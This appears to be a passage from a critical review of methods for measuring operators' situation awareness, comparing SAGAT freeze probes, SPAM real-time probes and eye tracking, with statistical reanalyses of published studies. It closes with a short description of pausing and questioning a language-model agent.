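SAGAT's score across all the studies was 85.5%. Endsley reached the 94% by removing studies that asked the queries only at the end of a trial, combined all the answers into a single score, or had small samples. Each of these makes real differences easier to miss, which is a good reason to distrust those studies. Endsley had also advised researchers since 1995 to score queries separately, so she didn't invent that criterion to improve the result.

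The removals must have been substantial. A score of 85.5% across 152 studies is 130 points. To raise it to 94%, she had to remove at least 13 studies, even if they had all scored zero, and more if some had scored points.

A filter like this is useful for judging how well SAGAT works when people use it as intended. It is a poor basis for ranking SAGAT above SPAM unless the SPAM studies go through the same filter, because removing small studies improves the score of any method that works at all. For example, if a method detects a real difference in half of small studies and 90% of large ones, and a third of the studies are small, removing the small studies raises its overall score from about 77% to 90%.

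Applying the rule about pooled scores to SPAM might leave few studies to count, because its users commonly average answer times over several questions. Durso's group, for example, averaged them separately for questions about the present and questions about the future. It is therefore fairer to compare SPAM's 64% with the 85.5% that SAGAT scored before any studies were removed. SAGAT still scores higher, but by about 21 points instead of 30.

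Part of that gap may come from the number of answers. Strybel's pilots answered 16 questions on each SAGAT flight, eight at each of two freezes. On SPAM flights they got one question every two minutes, so a flight of about 17 minutes would yield about nine answers. A researcher with roughly half as many answers will miss more differences, whatever the quality of each answer. Getting more answers is an advantage of freezing the task, but it doesn't show whether hiding the displays measures awareness more accurately.

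The studies behind the two scores also compared different things. Researchers may have used SAGAT more often to compare a good display with a terrible one, and SPAM to compare two decent ones. Experiments that use both methods on the same people and the same task avoid this problem. SPAM's forerunner did better in one such experiment, the chess study, but Durso's team ran it, just as Endsley ran the review in which SAGAT did better. It would be more useful for an independent group to test both methods, with the same number of answers from each operator, than to count published results again.

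### Does SPAM disturb the work less?

Probes in a running task appear to harm performance more often than SAGAT does. In Endsley's review, performance suffered in six of 15 studies of probes in a running task and in none of 11 studies of SAGAT. If harm were equally common with both methods, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Many people still expect SPAM to interfere less because it doesn't pause the task, and ten American controllers who tried both methods in a 2000 experiment, which Endsley helped to run, rated SAGAT as more intrusive.

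But some of the six are weak evidence. In the experiment by Strybel and colleagues, 13 pilots flew simulated approaches to Dallas–Fort Worth while keeping a set distance behind another aircraft. Their speed varied more on flights with SPAM questions than on flights with freezes, which suggests less steady control, but their workload ratings didn't differ. There were no flights without questions for comparison, so the SPAM questions may have disturbed the pilots, or the two freezes may have helped them by giving them time to think.

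The submarine study with uncertain contact locations is another of the six, but the reported difficulty was that experts took a long time to accept questions, not that their performance dropped. If these two studies don't count as harm, the tally falls to four out of 15, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Better evidence comes from experiments that include sessions without questions. Three of these tested people with no air traffic control experience on a simple, game-like version of the job. In the first, by Durso, Bleckley and Dattel, SPAM did not significantly affect performance, although people did slightly better without questions on all three measures. Pierce and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2008 with additional measures. With questions, people took longer to accept new aircraft, gave fewer commands and brought fewer aircraft to the right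 destination in the right way.

Pierce then looked at the seconds around each prompt in a 2012 experiment. People gave fewer commands from 7 to 21 seconds after the prompt than during the same periods in sessions without questions, and the fewest between 7 and 14 seconds. They would have been answering and then resuming the task at about that time. They also handled fewer aircraft correctly, so they didn't make up for the lost time. They did not rate their workload any higher, which is another reason not to rely on people's own reports of whether a measure disturbs them.

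Zhang tested whether this would also happen in a realistic simulator. Sixteen students of air traffic management each worked two 15-minute sessions with 14 aircraft, one with four SPAM questions and one without. They gave significantly fewer commands in the session with questions. Zhang excluded the time spent on questions and answers, so the drop wasn't simply due to the students being busy talking. But they made almost the same number of errors (2.75 against 2.69), and aircraft spent about as long in the sector (774 seconds against 771). Fewer commands may even mean tidier control. The students rated their workload about five points higher on a 120-point scale in the session with questions, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

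Students gave fewer commands in the session with questions over the whole period Zhang analyzed, from a minute before each prompt to a minute after it, and the gap between the two sessions did not grow significantly after the prompt. The data therefore don't establish Zhang's conclusion that performance got worse immediately after the questions. The students may have held back because they were expecting questions, an effect Endsley tested for with her fighter pilots. With only 16 students, the study could also have missed a real drop after the prompt.

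Loft and colleagues, however, found that SPAM wasn't disruptive in the simulated submarine task where SAGAT slightly increased workload. The harm from SPAM probably depends on how much spare attention the task leaves. A sonar operator tracking slow-moving vessels can more easily spare ten seconds for a question than an air traffic controller with several aircraft waiting for instructions.

Cueing may also be a bigger problem than with a freeze, because the operator can act on a question at once. One question in Durso's study of instructors was whether two named aircraft would be "traffic for each other", meaning the controller would have to keep them apart. An expert had judged every question important and chosen when to ask it, so the controller could infer that the pair needed attention while both aircraft were still moving on her screen.

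### Waiting for a quiet moment

The ready prompt protects the work by letting operators delay the question, but the more they delay, the less their answers represent the whole task. An instructor who lets the phone ring for 10 seconds, or a submariner who waits for 20, has probably finished with whatever was urgent. The researcher therefore measures what the operator understood at a convenient moment instead of a random one, as intended. Operators also leave some prompts unanswered, most likely when they are busiest.

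Letting controllers accept questions only in quiet periods can hide the difference a study is looking for. Suppose controllers are busy 40% of the time. In quiet periods, they can answer 90% of the questions with either of two displays. In busy periods, they can answer 70% with display A but only 50% with display B. Random sampling would give averages of 82% and 74%. If controllers accept questions only in quiet periods, both displays will score 90%, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that they work equally well.

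Timing the answers doesn't solve this, because people answering in quiet periods will be about equally fast with both displays. A longer wait before accepting a question might show that display B leaves people busier. But many other things affect that wait, so it is a poor substitute for knowing what people understood while they were busy.

Defenders of real-time probes reply that researchers can remove the harm by asking more considerately. In three of the studies in Endsley's review, a computer delivered the prompts, operators could skip them, and the questions did no measurable harm. It is hard to tell which of the two changes helped, but permission to skip seems more likely, because it lets operators ignore a question when answering would interfere most with the task. Strybel's pilots also got their prompts as text on a screen, with a sound to alert them, and their speed still varied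 more than it did with freezes.

That remedy makes the sampling problem worse. If a controller gets 20 prompts, skips six and answers 13 of the other 14 correctly, she scores 93%, or 65% if the researcher counts the skipped prompts as wrong. Neither figure is right, since she may have known some of the answers she had no time to give. The gap between them shows how much the score depends on what she was doing when she didn't reply, and reporting only the 93% hides this. SAGAT doesn't have this problem because the operator can't postpone a freeze.

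Some tasks can't be frozen. According to Loft and colleagues, defense researchers became interested in SPAM because it would let them question submarine crews during exercises at sea without pausing the exercise. A biased sample may be better than none there, provided the researchers find out how biased it is. They could record how many vessels the crew is tracking and how fast the situation is changing, both when each prompt appears and when the operator accepts it. If operators regularly accept only after the situation has calmed down, the answers describe awareness in calm conditions, and the researchers would need another way to study awareness in busy ones.

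## Do the answers predict what people do?

Designers compare displays with SAGAT or SPAM because they expect better-informed operators to do better work. If that expectation is wrong, a new display could improve people's answers without making anyone safer. Researchers test the expectation by correlating query scores with a measure of performance, such as how many hazards a driver avoids.

Endsley's 2021 review reports average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for queries asked only at the end of a trial. Its headline figure is 89.6%, the share of possible points that studies received for predicting performance. All four numbers overstate the link between answers and performance.

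### How strong is the link overall?

The scoring behind the 89.6% was generous because a single significant correlation earned a paper the full point. If the true correlation were only 0.29, the typical paper that Bakdash and colleagues describe would have a 79% chance of earning the full point and about a 12% chance of earning the half point for a near miss. Such papers would earn about 85% of the points on average, and papers that report more correlations would earn more. A moderate relationship would therefore produce a score close to 89.6%.

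Leaving out the weaker correlations inflated Endsley's averages too. With 24 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.27 to approach significance, so the averages left out any lower correlation from a study that size. Ten of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues rechecked also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if each came from a different person. One had 10 participants and reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant, using a calculation that would be right for 54 participants. With 10, the correlation would have had to reach 0.63 to be significant.

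Bakdash (2021), with a partly different team, then did a new literature search and combined 678 effects from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26. At that correlation, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the operator with the higher awareness score in a randomly chosen pair will also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of 0.46 would raise this to 65%. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness scores may not usefully predict performance in some settings.

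Bakdash concludes that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. That may be too pessimistic, because errors in measuring awareness or performance lower the correlation between them. The correlation between actual awareness and performance is probably stronger than 0.26, although 0.26 is still the relevant figure for someone who has only the scores. Unreported results have the opposite effect, making the correlation look stronger than it is. In 14 of the papers from Endsley's review, researchers tested a total of 139 associations without giving the figures, usually mentioning at most that they weren't significant.

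A newer meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Many of those effects concern what influences awareness, such as the type of task, so fewer than 265 bear on performance. Still, the result agrees better with the reanalysis than with Endsley's averages.

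Results vary widely between studies. The table shows some of the SAGAT results that de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) collected in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*.

| Task | People | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding crashes in a driving simulator | 190 | 0.44 |
| Medical simulation | 97 | 0.47 for one measure, not significant for two others |
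| Missile control | 42 | Not significant |
| Handling in-flight emergencies | 41 | 0.41 |
| Control room work | 36 | Not significant |
| Air traffic control | 18 | 0.52 |
| Medical simulation | 16 | 0.81 |

The highest correlation comes from the smallest study. With 16 people, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance, and researchers and journals prefer to publish significant results, so published correlations from small studies tend to be too high. The driving study is the most trustworthy of these studies because of its size. It also averaged each person's scores over at least 84 trials, which removes much of the noise, so a study with three or four freezes per person will probably find a correlation below 0.44.

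### Remembering cars and avoiding them

Gugerty and Tirre's driving experiments, which also linked recall to memory ability, show that the connection between what people recall and what they do can be unstable. People watched 18- to 35-second animated scenes of a three-lane highway and imagined that their car was on autopilot. When the scene disappeared, they marked the positions of the other cars on a bird's-eye view. In some scenes, another car moved into their lane and would hit them unless they pressed a key to speed up, slow down or change lanes.

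The researchers tried to separate what drivers noticed from how well they chose a response. Pressing any key in time, even the wrong one, counted as detecting the hazard. A second measure was how many cars in the blind spots a driver avoided steering into. A driver who accelerated into the hazard could still get a perfect score on both measures. Only the third measure, avoiding a crash, required the right response.

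The table shows how closely each measure was related to accurate recall in two experiments. The first had 35 participants and the second had 46, who did half as many trials. Reliability here is how well scores from one half of the trials agreed with scores from the other half.

| Driving measure | Correlation, first experiment | Reliability, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment | Reliability, second experiment |
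|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hazards | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.68 |
| Avoiding cars in the blind spots | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Avoiding crashes | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, people who recalled the traffic more accurately also drove better. In the second, recall still predicted crashes, but it was unrelated to how well people detected hazards or avoided cars in their blind spots. Gugerty and Tirre again attribute the missing relationships to unreliable driving scores. Recall scores were more reliable because each trial gave four to seven car positions but only one driving response.

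This explanation doesn't go far enough. Measurement error lowers a correlation by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The reliability of recall was above 0.90 in both experiments. The drop in the reliability of hazard detection from 0.80 to 0.68 would, by itself, have lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.55 × √(0.68/0.80), or about 0.51, but the correlation fell to zero. Crash avoidance, the least reliable measure, kept the strongest correlation. Chance is also an unconvincing explanation, since two samples of this size would differ this much on hazard detection only about once in 200 times.

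Practice may explain the difference. In the first experiment, people did 84 recall trials on one day and 84 trials combining driving and recall on another, and after every recall they saw where the cars had actually been. The second experiment had 42 trials of each type. With more practice, people may have learned to follow the traffic closely and then used the same knowledge for both driving and recall. This is only a guess, but if it is right, doing the recall trials helped to create the relationship they were meant to measure.

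Another result shows why recall of the whole scene can be a poor guide to how well people drive. As the number of cars rose from four to seven, the share that people recalled fell from about 95% to 80%, but their driving got no worse. A driver mainly needs to know about the few cars close to her, and people remembered nearby cars best. When a hazard appeared, they recalled the dangerous car more accurately than the others, but their recall of the traffic as a whole got worse. A driver who concentrated on the hazard could therefore get a lower score for the whole scene.

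### When the queries resemble the task

A freeze probe predicted performance better in a military planning exercise that Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. Twenty students at Brunel University in England played a commander preparing for combat on their own campus. As reports from imaginary field agents appeared on a screen, the students used a map to mark tall buildings, routes, hostile areas and incidents such as a sniper or a fire. Their performance score was the share of the 25 markers on an expert's map that they placed correctly.

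The exercise froze at random points for SAGAT-style queries. Afterwards, the students filled in SART, the self-rating scale, and answered interview questions about their decisions. The researchers turned each interview into a network of linked ideas and compared it with an expert's network. Only the freeze scores significantly predicted the accuracy of the maps, with a correlation of 0.66. With 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

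No two of the three measures correlated significantly, and Salmon and colleagues conclude that they measure different things. That is plausible, given how different the questions are, but the study was so small that it would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. The results give good reason to doubt that any two of the measures are close substitutes, but they don't show that the measures are unrelated.

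A more serious problem is that the queries resemble the task. The students had to mark fires, buildings and enemy positions, and some queries asked how many of these there were and where. A student can't mark a fire she doesn't know about, and marking it helps her remember it. De Winter and colleagues raise a similar objection to the correlation of 0.56 in McGowan and Banbury's driving study, where both the queries and the performance test were about what would happen next.

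But overlap doesn't fully explain the results of the planning exercise. The Level 1 queries were the most similar to the map task, yet their scores didn't correlate significantly with map accuracy. Scores on the Level 2 queries, which asked for judgments such as which locations were most vulnerable, had a correlation of 0.69 with it. The Level 3 queries were too hard to be informative, because no student scored more than one point on them.

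Whether overlap between the questions and the performance measure is a fault depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to predict performance on a particular task can reasonably ask about exactly what that task requires. But to show that better awareness generally leads to better work, they need a performance measure that doesn't repeat the questions.

### Predicting a person or predicting a decision

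Nearly all these correlations compare different people. They can show that people who usually score well also tend to perform well, but not that someone performs better at the moments when she is better informed. Suppose one controller answers 80% of queries correctly and handles traffic well, while another answers 60% correctly and handles it less well. General ability could explain both differences, even if neither controller's performance varied with what she knew at the time.

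Loft and colleagues separated the two comparisons in *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018). Participants answered SAGAT queries and rated their workload during a simulated submarine task. Those with higher awareness scores performed better. But changes in a person's own awareness score over time did not predict how well that person performed next, whereas a rise in their workload rating predicted worse performance.

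SAGAT scores averaged over many stops can help identify which operators are likely to do well. But answering badly at one stop doesn't necessarily mean a controller is about to make a mistake. Similarly, one answer from an AI agent may not predict its next step.

A single stop is also a noisy measure. If a controller knows 70% of the answers and gets six randomly chosen queries, chance alone gives her score a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If her real awareness has a standard deviation of 10 points from stop to stop, only about 22% of the variance in her scores comes from changes in awareness. A true correlation of 0.5 between her awareness and what she does next would then be measured as about 0.24. Workload ratings don't depend on which queries are drawn, which may be one reason they predicted better.

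The submarine study therefore doesn't prove that a person's awareness at a given moment is unimportant, and Loft and colleagues call for more research. In a fairer test, researchers would ask several questions that all bear on one upcoming decision, and repeat this many times with the same person. They could then see whether her decisions were worse after wrong answers than after right ones. The questions might prompt her to notice something she had missed, so for comparison she should also make some decisions without being questioned first.

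### Acting without being able to explain, and knowing without acting well

Skilled people may act on knowledge they can't report. A driver deep in conversation can cover several miles and remember nothing about the road, though she must have noticed the car ahead to keep her distance from it. After years of practice, she can lift her foot when she sees brake lights without deliberately thinking that the car in front is slowing down. If someone stopped the drive and asked about that car, she might not be able to answer. De Winter and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of freeze probes, because someone who drives perfectly well could still score low.

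Endsley had answered this objection in 1995. She argued that people can retrieve information from long-term memory even if they processed it automatically, and that multiple-choice questions make this easier than open questions. She also argued that people who expect questions will try harder to remember. This last argument weakens another part of her case, because if expecting questions makes people memorize things they would normally leave to habit, a SAGAT trial no longer measures what they know in ordinary work.

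Gugerty and Tirre were partly looking for knowledge that guides action but doesn't appear in recall. Their first experiment gave little sign of it. Accurate recall correlated with good driving, and they concluded that both drew on the same conscious knowledge, at least in emergencies. The missing correlations in the second experiment are only weak evidence for the opposite view, because a correlation can be missing for many reasons. Comparing the two measures trial by trial would give better evidence. If drivers avoided a car in the blind spot and then left it off the map more often than lucky choices could explain, they would be using knowledge they couldn't report.

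Someone can know the situation and still act badly. A controller who spots a conflict still has to choose which aircraft to turn, then give the instruction correctly and in time. Endsley accepts that people can make wrong decisions with perfect awareness and good ones with poor awareness. In Gugerty and Tirre's experiments, noticing a hazard correlated with avoiding crashes at 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. Some drivers evidently reacted to a hazard in time but chose the wrong response.

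The relationship between awareness and performance may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) report for teams in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a curved relationship. For example, if extra knowledge stops helping once operators know enough to do the job, a study of experts could find almost no correlation even though a serious loss of awareness would be disastrous.

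### Do eye movements predict better?

De Winter and colleagues propose measuring awareness by where people look, which requires no pause and no recall. They tested this on 86 engineering students, who watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The pointers moved at random, and the students pressed the space bar whenever one crossed a marked line. The gaze score was the share of crossings for which a student looked at the correct dial within half a second. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew the positions of the pointers from memory. A drawn pointer counted as correct if it was on the same side of the line as the real one.

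The gaze score correlated at 0.78 with the share of crossings a student detected, compared with 0.20 for the freeze probe. For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and responding was only 0.31. Students responded to 61% of crossings when they had looked at the dial and 28% when they hadn't. Some of that 28% may be luck, because crossings occurred almost once a second and pressing the space bar didn't show which dial a student was responding to. Here too, a person's average performance was much easier to predict than what she did at a particular moment.

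The freeze probe was unlikely to do well in this comparison. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right, and the students averaged 57.7%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, but chance alone would produce about 7.6 points with 42 right-or-wrong answers, so only about a fifth of the variance could reflect real differences between students. By a rough estimate, the correlation of 0.20 would have been about 0.43 without this noise, which is no longer negligible. The pointers also moved randomly, so there was nothing for the students to understand. In that respect the task was more like remembering the Petersons' lists of consonants than flying a plane, and de Winter and colleagues agree that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task.

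The gaze score, however, had a built-in advantage. A student normally has to be looking at a pointer to see it cross a line, so looking was almost part of the performance it was supposed to predict. De Winter and colleagues reject performance-based measures of awareness as circular, but their own measure is nearly circular too. They leave open whether gaze can predict later performance, which would be a much better test.

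Eye tracking outside the laboratory also requires a researcher or a computer to identify what is worth looking at. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a moped rider about to pass a parked sports car that has a driver inside and its front wheels turned toward the road. Researchers can credit the rider for looking at the car only if it has been identified as a possible hazard. Even then, the rider may look straight at the car and not realize that it could pull out. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who look but fail to see cause a sizeable share of collisions. Asking the rider what the car might do next would test whether they had understood the danger.

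Eye tracking and SAGAT can agree when researchers choose sensible things to track. Moore and Gugerty (2010) found that air traffic controllers who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft performed better and also scored higher on SAGAT. Gaze is more useful for finding when a controller stopped checking an aircraft, because it gives a continuous record. But if a controller looked at two converging aircraft and did nothing, only her answer to a question could show whether she had noticed the conflict.

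## What makes an answer right, and is situation awareness one thing?

Researchers need an answer key to score the answers. The simulator supplies it for some queries, but for others somebody has to decide what the operator should have thought, and the scores for those queries are only as accurate as that decision.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can check an answer about altitude against the simulator's log, but scoring some answers takes judgment even with a log. In SACRI, nuclear operators are asked how a quantity has changed compared with the recent past, so the researchers have to choose how far back "recent" goes and how large a change counts. If the water level has risen by 1%, whether "same" is the right answer depends on the threshold they chose.

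Other answers require a calculation. Two aircraft at the same altitude, 40 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other at 480 knots each, will be within five miles of each other in about 2.2 minutes if neither turns. A controller who has already decided to turn one may answer that there will be no conflict, which won't match the answer key. Researchers can't settle the right answer by watching what happens after the restart, because a controller who foresees a conflict will normally prevent it. The query therefore has to include the condition "if nobody intervenes".

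Scoring answers about what a situation means usually requires an expert. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) reviews several medical versions of SAGAT. In one, surgeons and residents worked through simulated trauma cases, and the answer key combined facts with expert opinion. In another, medical students answered open questions during simulated cardiac emergencies and could earn half a point for a partly correct answer, so someone had to decide how much of an answer was enough.

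Moens and colleagues describe comparing operators' answers with those of experts who know the whole situation as a verifiable test of accuracy. That is true only if the experts are right. Suppose the experts' answer key for two-option questions is right 85% of the time. An operator who is always right will score 85%, and one who is right 80% of the time will score 71% if her mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, so a 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 14 points. The problem is worse if operators and experts learned the same mistaken belief in training, because answers that repeat the mistake are then marked correct.

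Researchers often have experts check the questions but not the answers. For *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* (2025), three experts rated how relevant 30 queries were to an emergency nurse's work, and the researchers dropped the three queries with low ratings. This is a sensible way to choose queries, but to test the answer key, the experts would have to answer the queries independently, and the researchers would have to report how often the experts agreed.

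Some questions have no single right answer. Stephen Small, who wrote about simulator training for anesthesiologists in Garland and Endsley, found it hard to keep bias out of the judging. The trainees worked in different styles, many of which were probably acceptable, and the medical literature was unsettled on some points. "Which problem would you treat first?" may have two or three defensible answers, and so may a question about which direction a research project should take. Marking such answers against one expert's choice measures how far people share that expert's preferences. Researchers can still learn from the answers, for example by comparing them with what the person goes on to do, but a percentage correct is the wrong way to summarize them.

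### What could the operator have known?

An answer key can be accurate and still be unfair to the operator. Richard Pew, a researcher at the technology company BBN, distinguished three levels of awareness in his chapter of Garland and Endsley. Ideal awareness is everything the operator needed to know, as judged by experts who can study the situation at leisure or even after the fact. Obtainable awareness is the part of this that a person could realistically have acquired. Actual awareness is what the operator knew.

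Say a controller needs 20 facts at a given moment. Her displays and radio provide 18 of them, a capable person could keep up with 15, and she knows 12. She has 60% of the ideal 20 and 80% of the attainable 15. Pew thought better design could narrow the gap between ideal and attainable awareness, while the gap between attainable and actual awareness shows differences between people and the need for training. Charles Billings, who wrote a commentary on the same conference, set the attainable level higher, at what a perfect observer would take from all the available information. By his standard she has 12 of 18, or 67%.

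Endsley judges answers to difficult queries against perfect knowledge, which is Pew's ideal. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the operator missed something or never had a chance to learn it, which is a serious flaw when judging a trainee.

The ideal is the better standard for comparing displays, because testing operators only on what their display shows makes the test easier when the display leaves facts out. If display A shows all 20 facts and its operators know 14, while display B shows only 12 and its operators know 9, B scores higher on that test, 75% to 70%, even though its operators know less.

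### Does a loss of awareness explain a mistake?

In 2015, Endsley argued that her critics had misunderstood her model. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed and strongly endorsed the concept as useful in practice. But some of the objections are about how people use the concept, and a correct reading of the model doesn't answer them.

One of these is that the concept easily leads to circular explanations. An investigator may conclude that a pilot hit a hillside because he had lost situation awareness, when the main evidence for that loss is the crash itself. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepts the term as a description of something worth studying but warns against treating it as a cause. In his chapter of Garland and Endsley, he compares it to caloric, a substance that scientists once believed flowed from hot objects to cold ones. Caloric seemed to explain differences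 in temperature but mostly renamed them. Billings makes the same complaint about accident research, arguing that an abstraction can't cause an accident the way diverted attention or a lack of time can.

Flach adds that the calorie remained a useful measure after scientists abandoned the theory of caloric. Query scores could be useful in the same way, even if no single thing in the operator's head corresponds to "situation awareness".

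Endsley's model treats awareness as separate from decisions and performance, which answers the charge of circularity in principle. In practice, it works only if somebody measures awareness separately from the mistake. A freeze probe does that. If a controller can't name a converging pair when the simulator stops, and later lets the two aircraft come too close, her earlier answer is independent evidence that she had missed the problem. (It still doesn't prove that missing it caused the error, since she may have been overloaded and done both things badly.)

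Accident investigators seldom have evidence of this kind. The objection therefore counts against Endsley's finding that most airline accidents involving pilot error also involved a problem with situation awareness. The people who classified those accidents knew how each flight had ended and often had to infer from that what the crew had noticed.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher in Australia, is more concerned with how such judgments affect the people involved. After an accident, anybody can find something the crew missed. In Dekker's view, calling this a loss of situation awareness only compares what the crew knew then with what the investigator knows now. He has described criminal cases in which prosecutors presented a lapse in awareness as negligence, as if people had a duty to know everything that later proved important.

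This objection remains despite Endsley's defense of her model, because courts can misuse even a sound concept. Holding people to the attainable standard instead of the ideal one would help, but investigators would also have to establish what had seemed worth checking at the time.

Freeze probes are less exposed to hindsight, because every operator answers questions before anyone knows how the trial will end. But hindsight can still bias the answer key if the expert who writes it has watched the whole scenario. That expert knows which small change turned out to matter, and may decide that any competent operator would have seen its importance. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing the expert the scenario only up to the freeze.

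### Can a system be aware?

Dekker's objection concerns blame that falls on one person. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to him, offers another way to avoid this blame by arguing that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. It applies the theory of distributed situation awareness from Stanton, Stewart and colleagues' *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006). In this theory, awareness is the knowledge in use for a particular task across a whole system, held partly by people and partly by devices. The theory focuses on whether the right knowledge gets to the right place as the situation changes.

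In a busy airspace, a pilot knows how much fuel she has, the controller knows which aircraft are converging, and a computer stores the flight plans. None of them needs all of this information. If researchers ask the controller about fuel during a freeze probe, they might mark him wrong for not knowing something that is the pilot's job to know.

Endsley replied in 2015 that this confuses awareness with its sources. A display can contain information without being aware of it, and information that nobody has noticed isn't awareness. She also objected that, on the distributed view, awareness would be sufficient as long as the information was somewhere in the system. The Turkish Airlines crash seems to support her, since the airspeed indicator didn't help while nobody was reading it.

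But the theory of Stanton and his colleagues also requires the system to use the knowledge appropriately, and the system in that cockpit did not. They could describe the accident as a failure in the interaction between the faulty altimeter system, the automatic throttle and the pilots, which is arguably more useful to a designer than saying that the pilots weren't aware of their speed. "Aware" is an odd word for a cockpit. Without it, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to study the person or the whole system.

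Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-Of-Science*, later concluded that no single approach suits every problem, and recommended choosing an individual, team or system model to fit the problem. A freeze probe suits questions about individuals. Researchers can combine the scores of a team, but they have to decide how. If two crew members each answer six out of ten queries correctly, they may share as few as two correct answers and cover all ten queries between them, or share all six and miss the same four. A larger overlap helps them coordinate, but it leaves more that neither of them knows.

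### One quantity or many?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, questioned whether even one person's awareness is a single thing. They called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", in a passage that Moens and colleagues quote. A pilot has to direct her attention, recognize patterns, remember instructions and work out what will happen next. On this view, giving these activities one name doesn't help us understand them.

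Endsley answers that these are processes, and that situation awareness is the knowledge they produce. The distinction holds up reasonably well, since a freeze probe measures what the pilot knows, however she came to know it. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, would still object to separating the mind from the situation, because he treats the two as a single system. But none of this shows that the knowledge is a single quantity that a person can have more or less of. If it were, people who knew more than others about one part of the situation would tend to know more about the rest.

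Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, the index that ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 in the study of nursing students. It depends on how strongly the answers to different queries correlate and on how many queries there are. If the answers to all the queries vary by similar amounts, the formula is

α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of queries and r is the average correlation between them. With ten queries, an alpha of 0.37 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.06, and an alpha of 0.72 to about 0.2. So knowing that a student got one answer right would say little about whether she got another one right. Adding queries raises alpha even if they are no more closely related. Forty queries with an average correlation of 0.06 would have an alpha of about 0.7, which many researchers would accept.

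The other evidence on SAGAT's reliability is no better. Moens and colleagues call it positive, but it comes from Ghaderi and colleagues, who rated it more harshly. They rated internal consistency, which alpha measures, as indeterminate for the surgeons' version and insufficient for a 31-query version for nursing students, and they judged the quality of the evidence to be very low for both. Lavoie developed the nursing version with the help of 15 critical care experts in *Testing nursing students' clinical judgment in a patient deterioration simulation scenario*.

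The correlations between SACRI's scores for past, present and future ranged from −0.26 to 0.20, and none was significant. That gives no sign of a single underlying quantity, but the sample was too small to rule one out. At that size, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

Weak correlations can have several causes. Operators guess, and a single right-or-wrong answer is a crude measure of what someone knows. If watching the enemy closely leaves a pilot less time to check her fuel gauge, the two kinds of knowledge could be negatively correlated even with perfect measurement. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many answers from each person to each query, so that the guesses average out.

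A high alpha wouldn't settle the question either. *Situational awareness, relational coordination and integrated care delivery to hospitalized elderly*, a study in Dutch hospitals, used the name SAGAT for nine items that staff answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Alpha was 0.92, far higher than for the nursing students. But ratings on a scale have no answer key, and people who feel well informed will probably rate themselves highly on every item, so alpha can be high even when they are wrong about the situation.

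Low internal consistency does little harm when researchers compare two displays and score each query separately. They can find out whether more pilots can report their fuel with one display than with the other, regardless of whether those pilots also know the enemy's position. Low consistency does cause harm when researchers add up the scores and treat the total as the amount of awareness a person has.

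Many studies still combine the three levels into one score. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* (2026), a trial of trauma training in Iran, gave trainees seven items on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection, for a total score between 0 and 17. Suppose one trainee gets all seven perception items, no comprehension items and three projection items right, and another gets three, four and three. Both score 10, although the first understood none of what the test asked about and the second understood all of it. Perception also counts for nearly twice as much as comprehension, only because it has more items.

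Endsley's 2021 review gives some support to separate scoring. The 94% sensitivity score came from the 64 studies left after she removed those that pooled all the answers or had other faults. The 88 removed studies must have scored about 79%, but the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to pooling.

Scoring by level is a compromise, since knowing one's altitude and remaining fuel are both Level 1 but may be only weakly related. If a decision requires one number, the researchers should decide before the study how much each kind of knowledge matters for the job, and publish the separate results beside the total.

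## What happens when a language-model agent is paused and questioned?

A language-model agent is a language model that does a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading what they return. Suppose its task is to find out why an image classifier has become less accurate. A program called the harness sends the model all the text so far: its instructions, its earlier messages and the results of its commands. The model writes the next command, perhaps to open the training log. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.

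Between steps, the model does no work on the task, and almost everything it carries forward is in the stored text. A pause therefore only lengthens a gap that already exists. The experimenter can also question a copy of the agent, which is impossible with a fighter pilot. In this copy probe, she duplicates the text, adds a question to the duplicate, records the answer and deletes the duplicate, so the original run never contains the question. In an in-place probe, she adds the question to the agent's own conversation, where the question and the answer remain for every later step.

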